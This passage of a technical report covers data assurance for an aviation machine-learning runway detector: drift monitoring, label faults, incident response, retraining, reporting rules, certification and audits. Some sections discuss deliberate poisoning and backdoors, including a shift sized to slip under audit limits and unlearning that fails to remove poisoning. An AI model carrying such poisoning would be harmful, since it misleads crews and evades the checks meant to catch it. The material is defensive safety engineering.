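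With very large samples, by contrast, a statistical test can flag changes too small to matter. If 800 of a month's 36,000 approaches are in snow instead of the expected 720, the difference is three standard deviations, which a test would flag. But 800 is 2.2% of approaches, within the range of 1.6% to 2.4% that the third DQR allows. The developer should set thresholds by the size of change that could affect safety, and use the test to judge whether a change is real.

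The formula also assumes that the images are independent. As in the label audit, using many frames from a few approaches would violate this assumption, and the test would give too many alarms. Running many tests at once would do the same. Testing 20 independent measurements each month at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that month, even if nothing has changed.

Engineers can miss slow changes if they compare each month's data only with the previous month's. A lens that loses 1% of its brightness a month loses 21% in two years. The developer should therefore also compare each month's data with a fixed reference from the original data, allowing for seasonal differences.

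Tests that examine only the images cannot detect a change in the correct answer. If an airport moves the start of the landing area but the new markings look like the old ones, the images will seem normal even though the database is now wrong. Engineers can look for such errors by having people label a random sample of new images every month.

### How a false position becomes a training label

Fleet recordings are attractive training data because they show real runways in real weather, and software can label them cheaply from the aircraft's recorded position. But if that position is wrong, the labels will be wrong too. With the camera used in earlier examples, a sideways error of 30 m moves the labelled runway corners by 19 pixels at 3 nautical miles and 57 pixels at 1 nautical mile.

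Spoofing can make the recorded position consistently wrong in every frame of an approach, even though the images are genuine and the file's signature is valid. If spoofing near one airport shifts positions in the same direction for months, the next model trained on those recordings could learn the shift and apply it on days without interference. There seems to be no published case of this, but the only mistake it requires is trusting the recorded position.

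Wrong dates and times can cause subtler errors. The developer's script matches each image to the airport's weather report, so if the date is wrong, it could record a clear summer approach as a snowy one. Thomas and colleagues mention that Boeing's displays show an invalid GPS date as 11 November 2011, and a script that took this for a real date would look up the weather for that day in 2011.

The developer can compare the calculated corners with those the current model finds in the image, and have a person examine large differences. It shouldn't use the model's corners as the new labels, because the next model would learn the current one's mistakes. Recordings from a flight with any navigation alarm need particular care, even if the alarm ended hours before landing.

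NSA advises protecting new data in the same way as the original training data and verifying the system again whenever new data are added to the model. For the runway detector, every fleet recording should go through the full intake procedure, from quarantine to approval, before anyone uses it to train or test a model, adjust a threshold, or set a new reference for drift tests. If the reference came from tilted cameras, a tilted camera would look normal in the tests.

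## Responding to corrupted data and approving a retrained model

When engineers sort the fleet's disagreements by aircraft, place and time, the pattern may lead them back to the training data. Suppose every aircraft's runway detector places the right-hand edge of one runway slightly too far right, and the training labels for that airport contain the same error. An engineer who corrects the labels at once could overwrite the only record of what went wrong. The developer should therefore agree on an order of work in advance:

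1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the labels, scripts, logs and access records to storage that nobody on the project can change, and hash the copy.
2. Contain the fault. Stop all training runs and model releases that use the suspect data.
3. Find every dataset and model that the data reached.
4. Judge the effect on safety, using clean data.
5. Inform the authority, the airlines and anyone else the fault could affect.
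6. Restrict the function or withdraw it.
7. Repair the data and the model.
8. Verify the repair with tests that don't depend on the faulty data.
9. Return the function to service, and watch new recordings for the same error.

If the fault could mislead a crew on the next approach, the developer should warn the airlines before copying the data. Copying 3 TB takes more than four hours, which is too long to delay the warning.

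Part-IS requires a similar sequence for security incidents. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) requires design and production organisations to contain an attack, remove or limit its cause, and reach a safe state within a recovery time they have already defined. For example, the detector's developer might commit to having it switched off at an affected airport within 24 hours.

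### The shifted runway edge

The fault began with a script that converted the labels of all one million images to a new file format. A bug moved the labels for the runway's two right-hand corners 3 pixels to the right in 8,000 images, all from one airport where the survey aircraft carried a different camera.

The developer audited 3,000 random images after the conversion. About 24 came from that airport, so about 48 of the 12,000 corners were wrong, or 0.4%. Under the first DQR, up to 1% of corners can be outside the normal limits, and a single corner is grounds for rejecting a delivery only if it is more than 5 pixels out, so the labels passed. The test set couldn't reveal the error either, because all the airport's images were in the training set.

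Engineers can trace the error forward through the provenance records. The log links the script's hash to the label release it produced. Three training manifests list that release, the build records connect those manifests to models 4, 5 and 6, and the airlines know which aircraft carry each model. Because the developer keeps complete versions of the labels, engineers can also compare all one million labels before and after the conversion and confirm that the script moved exactly 8,000.

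The manifests won't show every way the error can spread. If annotators started from corners suggested by model 5, the labels on newer images may also be slightly shifted. Engineers should also check any alarm threshold or drift reference based on the three models' output.

To measure the damage, the developer collects 400 new frames from 40 approaches to the airport and has people mark them without seeing the old labels. It does the same at 20 other airports whose runways have similar paved shoulders, in case the models have learned to treat part of the shoulder as runway. The results might look like this:

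| Model | Trained on the shifted labels? | Average shift at the airport | Average shift at similar airports | Other known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.1 pixels | 0.1 pixels | Misses wet runways, so the developer withdrew it |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 pixels | 0.2 pixels | None |
| 5 | Yes | 2.6 pixels | 0.2 pixels | None |
| 6 | Yes, starting from model 5's weights | 2.7 pixels | 0.9 pixels | None |

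If the system estimated distance from the runway's width alone, 2.7 extra pixels would make the aircraft seem about 480 m closer to the runway than it is at 3 nautical miles, and 57 m closer at 1 nautical mile. Averaging several frames wouldn't help, because the error is in the same direction in all of them. The developer should compare both the average error and the errors in the worst frames with the limits in the safety assessment.

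### Choosing what to do with the fleet

Suppose the airport receives 12 of the fleet's 1,200 daily approaches, and all airports with similar shoulders receive another 48.

| Option | When it makes sense | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flying unchanged | The worst error is within the safety limits | Hard to justify at the airport itself |
| Exclude airports | The fault is local, and crews have other guidance | Affects 12 approaches a day, or 60 with the similar airports |
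| Return to an earlier model | The earlier model lacks the fault and is still acceptable | Models 4 and 5 have the fault, and model 3 misses wet runways |
| Retrain | The developer can correct the data and has time to test | Needed in the end, but too slow as a first response |

A data fault can affect every model trained on the faulty data, so going back one version, as software engineers naturally do to remove a new bug, may not fix it. Models 4, 5 and 6 all learned from the same labels, so returning to model 5 would remove most of the error at the similar airports but almost none at the original one. Even a model trained before the script ran needs the clean test, because an older script may have contained the same bug.

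The best immediate choice is to keep model 6 and tell crews not to use the detector at the original airport or the similar ones. This instruction needs no new software. The developer can start retraining in the meantime, and can lift the instruction at similar airports where further tests show that the error is harmless.

### If the shift was deliberate

Now suppose the log attributes the change to an engineer who was on leave that day, and the script contains a condition naming the airport. The 3-pixel shift also looks less like chance, since anyone who knew the audit rules would choose a value below 5. The order of work stays the same, but most steps become wider:

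| Step | After an honest mistake | With signs of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Copy the files and logs | Also copy whole disks and record everyone who handles them |
| Containment | Stop using the label release | Also block the account, replace its keys and limit who knows about the investigation |
| Tracing | Follow the script's output | Examine everything the account could write to, including the logs |
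| Clean test | Use newly marked images | Use images and people outside the suspect's reach, and search for triggers |
| Repair | Correct 8,000 labels | Restore data from a copy the suspect could not alter |
| Return | Confirm that the shift has gone | Also confirm that the intruder has no access left |

The developer now has to investigate the provenance records too. A hash stored with an airline before the script ran is better evidence than a log on the same network. The obvious shift may also be a decoy for a backdoor elsewhere in the data.

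Deliberate corruption also changes the safety assessment. EASA's guidance on Part-IS, *ED Decision 2023/009/R* (2023), warns that deliberate acts can violate assumptions about independence that hold for accidental failures. If the account used to corrupt the data could also edit the runway database, a crew's cross-check might contain a matching error. The developer should then assume that both the detector and the cross-check are wrong until it has tested them separately, and may have to withdraw the detector everywhere.

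Staff also need to know how the company will treat them. Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on occurrence reporting, protects people from punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience. This "just culture" protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Investigators should avoid treating the script's author as a suspect before they have evidence, because the next person who finds a labelling bug may otherwise keep quiet.

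### Retraining, fine-tuning or unlearning

Full retraining starts from new random weights and uses the corrected labels. It removes the influence of the 8,000 bad labels if the developer has found them all. But it may also change the model's answers on other inputs, as reordering the examples alone did in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

Fine-tuning continues training model 6 on corrected data. The new model probably stays closer to the old one, which makes regression testing easier. But if the developer uses only the 8,000 corrected images, the model may become worse at the other airports, so the training data should also include images from all of them. A small average shift after fine-tuning does not show that the old error is gone in all lighting conditions.

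Machine unlearning tries to change the weights directly, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the bad examples. One approach estimates the change with a formula. If $w$ are the current weights, replacing the bad labels $y_i$ with corrected ones $y_i'$ gives approximately

$$w' = w + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in B}\Big(\nabla\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)-\nabla\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i')\Big)$$

where $B$ is the set of bad examples, $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the weights would increase the error fastest, and $H$ describes how the total error curves around the current weights. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that the correction is small. For 25 million weights, $H$ would have about 625 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it.

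The evidence against relying on such methods is strong. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. The study didn't test runway detectors or accidental label shifts, which might be easier to undo. But a developer would have to show that for its own model, most convincingly by comparing it with a fully retrained one.

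The developer also needs to find the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues found that most methods, including retraining without the identified examples, work only if the developer has identified most of the manipulated data. The label comparison identifies all 8,000 images affected by the honest mistake, but the developer may not be able to identify most of the data manipulated in a deliberate attack.

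Exact unlearning is possible if the developer trains many separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting scheme described earlier, because it then has to retrain only the models that used the corrupted part. But the aircraft would have to run all the models in flight.

Unlearning saves little time for this detector. Full retraining takes eight processors about five days, while testing and approval will probably take months, and any method that changes the weights needs the same tests. The developer should therefore correct the labels and retrain from scratch. Fine-tuning could be a reasonable alternative after an honest mistake if the fully retrained model performs worse elsewhere. After a deliberate attack, continuing from a suspect model is a poor choice because backdoors partly survived such repairs in Dunnett and colleagues' experiments.

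### Reporting duties and deadlines

The developer may have to report a labelling bug even if it is not a security incident. The design rules collected in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope* require holders of design approvals to report any defect that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. They have 72 hours from identifying the possible unsafe condition, which may be days after someone first noticed the shift. Under Regulation 376/2014, individuals such as pilots and design engineers have 72 hours to report an occurrence after becoming aware of it, and their organisations have a separate 72 hours from when they become aware of it.

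Part-IS adds duties when there are signs that someone corrupted the data deliberately. The organisation must notify its authority as soon as it knows of an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to safety. According to the consolidated rules for airlines on EUR-Lex (2026), an airline must also tell the holder of the design approval if the incident affects an aircraft or its equipment. The detector's developer should therefore give airlines a contact they can reach at night.

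In the United States, 14 CFR 21.3 requires holders of design approvals to report a listed failure within 24 hours of determining that it has occurred, with extra time at weekends and on holidays. The list covers conventional problems such as fires and brake failures, and doesn't clearly include a shifted runway edge. Airlines have a broader duty to report under 14 CFR 121.703, including any defect they believe may endanger an aircraft.

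| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 376/2014 | Individual | 72 hours from becoming aware | Usually through the employer |
| EU 376/2014 | Organisation | 72 hours from becoming aware | First analysis within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months, if it finds a safety risk |
| EU design rules | Design approval holder | 72 hours from identifying a possible unsafe condition | First findings within 30 days; full analysis, in principle, within three months |
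| Part-IS | Approved organisation | Notification at once, report within 72 hours | Further report once it has identified its corrective actions |
| US 14 CFR 21.3 | Design approval holder | 24 hours from determining that a listed failure occurred | Investigation and corrective action if a defect caused it |
| US 14 CFR 121.703 | Airline | 96 hours after the end of the daily reporting period | Further information when available |

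US airlines must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The Transportation Security Administration requires them to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 24 hours.

The 72 hours are a maximum. For an immediate and particularly significant hazard, EASA wants a call or message at once with whatever details are available. It also accepts a single report of the same fault for several European reporting duties. If investigators later discover that an apparent accident was an intentional electronic intrusion, EASA expects the organisation to update its original notification.

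A company could postpone its safety assessment and claim that the reporting period hasn't started. To prevent this, the developer should set its own time limit for deciding whether a fault is reportable, such as 24 hours from the first credible sign. It should also keep the incident records for the detector's whole service life, although Part-IS requires only five years.

### Is a retrained model a minor or a major change?

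European rules classify every change to a certified design as minor or major. The CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, the UK's version of the rule, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The US definition in 14 CFR 21.93 is similar. An approved European design organisation can normally classify changes and approve minor ones itself under agreed procedures, but major changes usually go to EASA.

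Retraining is difficult to classify because it may alter all 25 million weights without changing a line of code. The CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* advises considering how a change in one discipline affects others. In the European examples, a deep change to the executable code of conventional level C software is major. Because the weights determine where the detector places the runway, the fact that the code is unchanged is a weak argument against classifying retraining as major too. It would be sensible to plan for a major change unless the authority agrees otherwise.

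EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* asks applicants to consult the agency whenever a change's classification is in doubt. A simple change may also be reclassified as minor if EASA plans to make it compulsory through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order. A short list that disables the detector at certain airports might qualify, but a new model probably wouldn't.

The impact analysis supports the classification by listing what changed and what each change could affect. For model 7, the changed inputs are 8,000 labels and the repaired script. The affected outputs include all the weights, the converted model and perhaps the detector's confidence values, on which the alarm thresholds depend. The camera, the ODD and the crew's procedures stay the same. The repair should be released separately, because if the developer also added 50,000 new snow images, nobody could tell which change caused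 a new error.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a repair hasn't damaged something that worked. The developer runs models 6 and 7 on the same images and studies those where only one of them is right. Suppose model 7 finds three runways that model 6 missed, but misses nine that model 6 found. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this bad for model 7 would be

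$$\frac{\binom{12}{9}+\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}}=\frac{299}{4096}\approx 7.3\%$$

That is suspicious enough that an engineer should look at all nine images, though it doesn't prove that model 7 is worse. If seven of the images show runways at dusk, the developer has probably found a real weakness.

The tests should also include newly marked images from the original airport, the similar airports and every scene that caused an earlier incident. The incident scenes belong in a separate regression set because, once engineers have trained models to handle them, good results on them no longer measure how the detector performs on unfamiliar runways.

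### When a test set is worn out

A test set gives weaker evidence each time the developer uses its result to decide what to do next. Suppose the limit is 10 misses in 100,000 images and a model's true miss rate is 15 in 100,000. The model still has about a 12% chance of passing, with ten misses or fewer, on 100,000 independent images. If the developer tests five equally bad versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. Results on the same images will be correlated, so the real chance is probably lower, but it still rises with each attempt.

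The developer can compensate for repeated attempts by setting a stricter pass mark. To have 95% confidence after one attempt that the true rate is below 10 in 100,000, it should accept no more than four misses. To allow five attempts with the same overall risk, it should accept no more than two misses in any attempt.

This correction works only if the quality team reports just "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass. The fifth version can then depend only on the fact that the first four failed. If the team reports a miss count between 0 and 19 each time, there are $20^4$, or 160,000, possible sequences of results before the fifth attempt, and the developer could respond differently to each. Showing engineers the missed images gives them even more information.

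Reusing a test set may do less harm in practice than this worst case implies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. A stable ranking is only partly reassuring when a model has to meet an absolute limit, because its accuracy can still drop on new data.

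A practical rule for the detector would be to retire a test set after five pass-or-fail results, or as soon as engineers have seen which individual cases the detector missed. The quality team needs a sealed replacement ready before then. The random 1% sample of fleet approaches supplies about 4,400 new ones a year, but only those at airports absent from the training set can test performance at unfamiliar airports.

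### Agreeing changes in advance

If every retraining needs a new negotiation, a developer may delay useful corrections. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* proposes adding oversight of retraining to established certification processes. This is a conceptual framework based on a literature review and expert interviews, so it doesn't settle which changes could go ahead under a plan agreed in advance.

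Medical device regulation has a more developed process for approving changes to AI. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications, how they will be made and tested, and their expected effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new submission for each one.

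A plan for the runway detector could permit corrected labels and new images within the existing ODD. It would keep the model's design unchanged and set the pass marks, the largest acceptable shift at any airport and the number of times the developer may use a test set. A new camera, a wider ODD or any sign of tampering would require a full review.

Aviation has no established equivalent for machine learning. EASA says it may bring material from Issue 02 into a certification project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will resolve a particular issue. A review item seems a reasonable place to propose such a plan. The first plan should probably cover only label corrections, because neither applicants nor the agency have experience of how often a retrained model passes its tests and then causes problems in service.

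### Fast repair or careful repair

Reporting deadlines create some of the pressure to hurry. An evaluation of the EU reporting rules published by EU Monitor found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline for a first analysis, but many in the industry consider it too short. EASA warns that rushing to finish an analysis within three months without establishing the root cause may harm safety. In its 30-day follow-up, EASA asks the design organisation for a risk assessment that supports continued safe operation, or for immediate measures until a better assessment is ready, but doesn't require a finished repair.

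EASA also accepts emergency measures based on incomplete information, even if they reduce the level of service. The organisation must document any added risk and how long it will last, and a manager with the right authority must accept that risk. Switching off the detector at the affected airports fits this description.

With that restriction in place, the original fault no longer misleads anyone, though crews on 60 approaches a day go without an advisory aid. If model 7 is rushed, a new fault in it could affect all 1,200 daily approaches. In one day, such a fault would expose as many approaches as the original fault would in 20 days without the restriction.

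The developer can use the time for a trial. Thirty aircraft could run model 7 in the background, without showing its output to pilots, and complete 3,000 approaches in 25 days. A trial that short can't test the limit of one latitude error in 10 million, but it would expose a gross mistake before the model reached the whole fleet.

Airbus could not wait as long in November 2025, because an A320 can't simply fly without its elevator and aileron computers. The runway detector is advisory, so pilots can land without it. If a fault affects the whole fleet and no earlier model is safe, the developer should switch the detector off everywhere and take the time to test the repair.

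## Assembling and auditing the assurance evidence

By the time model 7 is ready for approval, the runway detector's developer has label audits, signed manifests, build records, test results and years of recordings. A reviewer can't read them all, and valid records alone don't explain why anyone should trust the model. An assurance case does. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which demonstrates that a claim is true. Engineers often call an assurance case a safety case when the claim is about safety.

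For one small claim about the detector, the case might be:

- Claim: at least 99% of the corners in a delivery are within the label limits.
- Reasoning: people who hadn't seen the labels re-marked a random sample, so the result should hold for the whole delivery.
- Evidence: the results for 3,000 images.
- What could defeat it: the people who re-marked the images followed the same ambiguous instruction as the annotators.

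Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, use the word "defeater" for anything that weakens or invalidates such a claim. Their example is a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. From 46 papers they derived 16 criteria for recording defeaters, and they arranged these on a card with six questions. A card for the runway detector might look like this:

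| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Annotators and auditors may both have marked the end of the pavement instead of the start of the landing area |
| When? | During the review of label release 3 |
| Who raised it? | A former airport surveyor on the quality team |
| Where does it apply? | The 60 runways where the landing area starts partway along the pavement |
| Why does it matter? | The computed position could be hundreds of metres out |
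| How does the developer respond? | Compares the labels with surveyed coordinates, notes that a survey may be out of date, and reopens the card if the labelling instructions change |

Gohar and colleagues also want developers to record the challenges they rejected and why. Otherwise, a company could game an audit by listing only the defeaters it has already answered. The researchers have tried the cards in two case studies but not yet in user studies, so it is unclear how much they improve real reviews.

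### The AMLAS pattern for data

The University of York's AMLAS method builds an assurance case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a pattern, a template argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Developers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

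The main claim of the data pattern is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into two:

1. The data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible. A justification report, usually based on expert review and statistics, supports this claim.
2. The data meet those requirements. The developer argues this separately for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and supports each with validation results. A log explains the decisions made while collecting and preparing the data.

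The first claim is modest because data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) explains.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a stop-sign detector for British roads, whose images came from Germany and from a different camera. The developer removes images of signs that Britain doesn't use, and argues that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. Because the developer states this assumption openly, a reviewer can challenge it, for example by objecting that the cameras may still handle glare differently and asking for pictures of one scene taken with both.

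AMLAS also calls for verification data that developers never see and that over-represent difficult cases. The detector's sealed test set meets the first condition, but the detector's third DQR conflicts with the second because it requires realistic proportions. The proportion of difficult cases affects the measured failure rate. Suppose a model misses one runway in 1,000 in snow and one in 20,000 otherwise. If snow makes up 20% of the test images, the measured rate is 2.4 misses in 10,000, which exceeds the illustrative limit of one. With the 2% expected in service, it is 0.7. The developer can still use a difficult test set if it records the conditions in each image and weights the results to match the proportions expected in service.

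Validation results show that the data met the requirements when someone checked them, but the pattern doesn't include a claim that nobody changed the data afterwards or a claim that the training computer used the same files. The runway detector's argument needs both claims, because a developer could complete the pattern honestly and still miss an intruder who altered the labels a week later.

Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, including a complete safety argument for a wildfire alert system. These uses show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it prevents failures. Paterson and colleagues also list unanswered questions, including how to justify the desired properties of the data on safety grounds.

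### An argument or a list of objectives

In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to show compliance objective by objective, usually with a table that links each objective to a document. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried both approaches on one system, ADIMA. Its neural networks use the electrical behaviour of lights connected to an aircraft computer to identify their colour and condition. One version controls cabin lighting (level D) and the other emergency lighting (level A).

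They found working through EASA's objectives similar to following the existing software standard. The table made the omissions easy to see. It included many objectives on human factors, ethics and explanations, which they judged irrelevant because no crew member interacts with ADIMA. For DM-08, the final check on the data, they knew of no reliable way to decide how much data is enough.

Luettig and colleagues based their argument on the Overarching Properties, a framework developed by a working group with NASA and the FAA. The applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Applying the framework exposed several defeaters. The researchers could not show that the ODD was complete, had no measure of sufficient testing,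 and could not be sure they had found every cause of unintended behaviour.

The argument also contained a weak premise that they did not list as a defeater. They cited a random 80/20 split of the measurements as support for the training data, but they had measured each light 20 times. If they split the data by measurement, as their description suggests, about 99% of the lights would have had measurements in both the training and validation sets. The perfect validation score would then be weak evidence of how the network performs on lights that were not in the training set.

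A list of objectives makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject and lets an authority compare applicants. But the evidence can have a gap even when every objective is met. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a level D neural network could meet all the applicable software objectives even though nobody can trace its weights to requirements, because the objectives that cause the difficulty don't apply at that level. An assurance argument shows why each document matters and can fit an unusual system. However, its quality depends heavily on who writes it, and the authority must first agree to the approach.

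The runway detector's developer needs EASA's table anyway, so it can write each objective's number beside the claim that objective supports. Any objective that supports no claim, or any claim with no evidence in the table, is then worth questioning.

### The argument for the runway detector

The main claim about the detector could be that its data are fit for the approved use and that any remaining corruption is too small to break the safety limits. Five other claims support this one.

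| Claim | Evidence | A weakness | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer specified the right data | The ODD, the DQRs and the calculations linking them to the safety limits | Nobody may have thought of an important condition | A new camera, a wider ODD or a stricter safety limit |
| It acquired that data | Intake records, label audits and geometric checks | Auditors and annotators can share an error, and poisoned images can have correct labels | A new supplier or new labelling instructions |
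| The data stayed unchanged | Hash trees, signatures, root hashes held by outsiders and test restores | Someone may have changed a file before its first hash | An outdated signature method, a stolen key or a failed restore |
| Training used that data | Manifests, build records, comparison of the labels in memory and a repeated run | The same tampered library could affect both runs | A compromised library or a defective processor |
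| The data remain valid in service | Fleet recordings, drift tests and counts of missed runways | Recordings may be missing from the worst approaches | A new camera, changed runway markings or a crossed threshold |

All five claims have to be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if the doubts are unrelated, and could be as low as 75% if they are related. More work on a claim that is already nearly certain adds little, so the developer should concentrate on the weakest one.

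A single event can require the developer to review several claims. Suppose a new camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels instead of 3,500. At 3 nautical miles, a one-pixel error in the runway's width changes the estimated distance by about 230 m instead of 200 m, so the developer has to reconsider the label limits. The developer also has to show that the old images still resemble those from the new camera, and set new references for the drift tests. The developer doesn't need to review the claim that the archive stayed unchanged, because the new camera doesn't affect it.

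By contrast, when a signature method becomes outdated, nobody has to collect new images, but the developer must re-establish that the old files are genuine. If the manifests and build records were signed with the same kind of key, the developer must also re-examine the fourth claim. A list of the evidence supporting each claim makes such links easy to find.

AMLAS includes a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor, the software libraries and the inputs expected in service. The developer can attach a reopening event to each assumption, but the list will miss some events. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis whose deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, which prompted a review of the hazard analysis. The detector's developer should therefore review the whole argument once a year,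 even if no listed event has occurred.

The assurance argument can go out of date even when the files are well maintained. Sridhar and colleagues report that their airborne vehicle detector had version control for major changes to the model and dataset, but no structured process for updates after certification.

### An auditor's procedure

A reviewer who reads only the argument sees what its writer chose to include. An auditor can test the argument by choosing which samples to check, giving little notice and asking for demonstrations. Five tests cover most of the argument for the runway detector.

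1. Rebuild the history of a model in service. The auditor picks an aircraft from an airline's records and reads the model's hash from the aircraft itself. The developer then has to follow that hash back through the conversion record, build record and manifest to the images. If the aircraft carries model 6, which started from model 5's weights, the history must include model 5's data as well. The auditor can also ask the developer to train the model again and compare the result with the agreed tolerance.

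2. Trace random images forward. The auditor starts from the survey company's flight logs, because a sample from the developer's archive can't include an image that someone has removed. For each image, the developer shows every version of its label, the set it went into and the models that used it, or the reason for rejecting it. The auditor should also trace a few training images back to their flights, to catch images that came from nowhere.

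3. Restore an old release. This repeats the developer's yearly restore test, but the auditor chooses the release and the backup copy, and someone who didn't build the archive does the work using only the written instructions. The archived model should also get the same test score as in its approval report.

4. Plant known errors. The auditor adds 20 harmless errors to an isolated copy of a delivery, such as shifted corners, wrong dates and a runway that appears in two sets. Before the test, the auditor gives the quality manager a hash of the list of errors, so that nobody can change the list later. Afterwards, the developer destroys the copy.

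5. Find out who could have altered the logs. The auditor asks for the history of permissions, because today's list may look fine even if an engineer could edit both labels and logs for three months in 2027. The check should cover administrators, former employees, AI agents and anyone who can change the server's clock. The auditor also compares the log with hashes held by an airline, and tries to delete an entry from a copy.

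The fourth test can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the auditor plants $S$ errors and the staff find $s$ of them along with $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

For example, if the staff find 16 of the 20 planted errors and eight real ones, they would estimate that the data contains ten real errors, two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Carefully poisoned data is harder to find, so the staff shouldn't use the estimate to rule out an attack.

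### Warning signs

Some patterns in the records justify a closer look, although most have possible innocent explanations.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer first computed hashes after labelling | It installed the hashing system late | The survey company's original files |
| Someone created a year of log entries in one afternoon | The developer moved the log to new software | The old log, and hashes held outside the company |
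| No delivery has ever failed | The suppliers are very good | The raw audit marks and the results for planted errors |
| Two people approved 200 changes within seconds | They had already reviewed a draft | Their notes on the draft |
| A build record is older than the manifest it cites | A computer's clock was wrong | Timestamps from an independent service |
| Only one test result is on file | The first model passed | Usage records from the test computer |

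Late hashing is especially serious because a hash can't reveal changes made before it was computed, and nobody can correct the omission afterwards. The developer should hash every file on arrival and again when it accepts the delivery. For older data, the developer can compare the archive with the supplier's copy, if the supplier still has one.

### Process records or tests of behaviour

Engineers disagree about how much these records can establish about a learned model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML* that "assurance can only be provided by understanding the complex, iterative process" behind a model. In *Practical guidance*, they reason that data encode the requirements for a model, so any assurance argument must address data explicitly.

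The FAA puts more weight on the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the agency was concerned about the draft of ED-324, the joint standard, because it emphasised development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. It also expects them to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, systems that learn lack the engineering principles that normally guide design.

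A good process can still produce a bad model, and nobody has measured how much a signed log or a second approval lowers the failure rate. Some traditional measures of test thoroughness are also uninformative for neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one random input was enough to execute all of a network's code, so complete code coverage is almost no evidence of how the network behaves.

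Aviation has precedents for relying on tests. Luettig and colleagues describe European rules for low-visibility landing equipment that accept at least 46 successful approaches in a pass-or-fail trial, or 30 approaches with recorded deviations, at 90% confidence. By the audit formula, 46 successes with no failures mean that the failure rate is at most about 5% at that confidence level.

Rare failures are much harder to test for. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one runway in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. For the limit of one latitude error in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million independent approaches without an error, which would take the fleet 68 years. Process records can't prove that the detector meets that limit either, which is a good reason to keep an independent check on the position the detector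 reports.

Test results also depend on the test data. The AMLAS guidance cites a medical study in which the same model's measured error rate fell by 30% when the three eye specialists labelling the test data settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

ADIMA's classifier was perfect on the training and validation data, but it misidentified every motor and empty connection, usually with complete confidence. Luettig and colleagues discovered this only by testing it on unfamiliar inputs, and they used a second network to reject such inputs. In a later temperature test, the classifier mistook a green light for a blue one because the test data included a different type of green light. The test exposed this data error, but an engineer who didn't know where the data came from could have blamed the model.

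The FAA has accepted a combination of the two kinds of evidence. It approved a method of compliance for Collins Aerospace's level D cruising-altitude adviser after the company submitted test results and details of its data and training. The case doesn't show what evidence the FAA would accept for a more critical function. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an Overarching Properties approach to an AI-assisted runway alignment system, which is much closer to the runway detector than the Collins adviser is.

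The FAA and EASA positions overlap, since the FAA's list includes data completeness and EASA requires performance tests. An assurance case should rely mostly on tests to address ordinary label errors, and more on records to address backdoors and damage to the test set.

### Independence, cost and small suppliers

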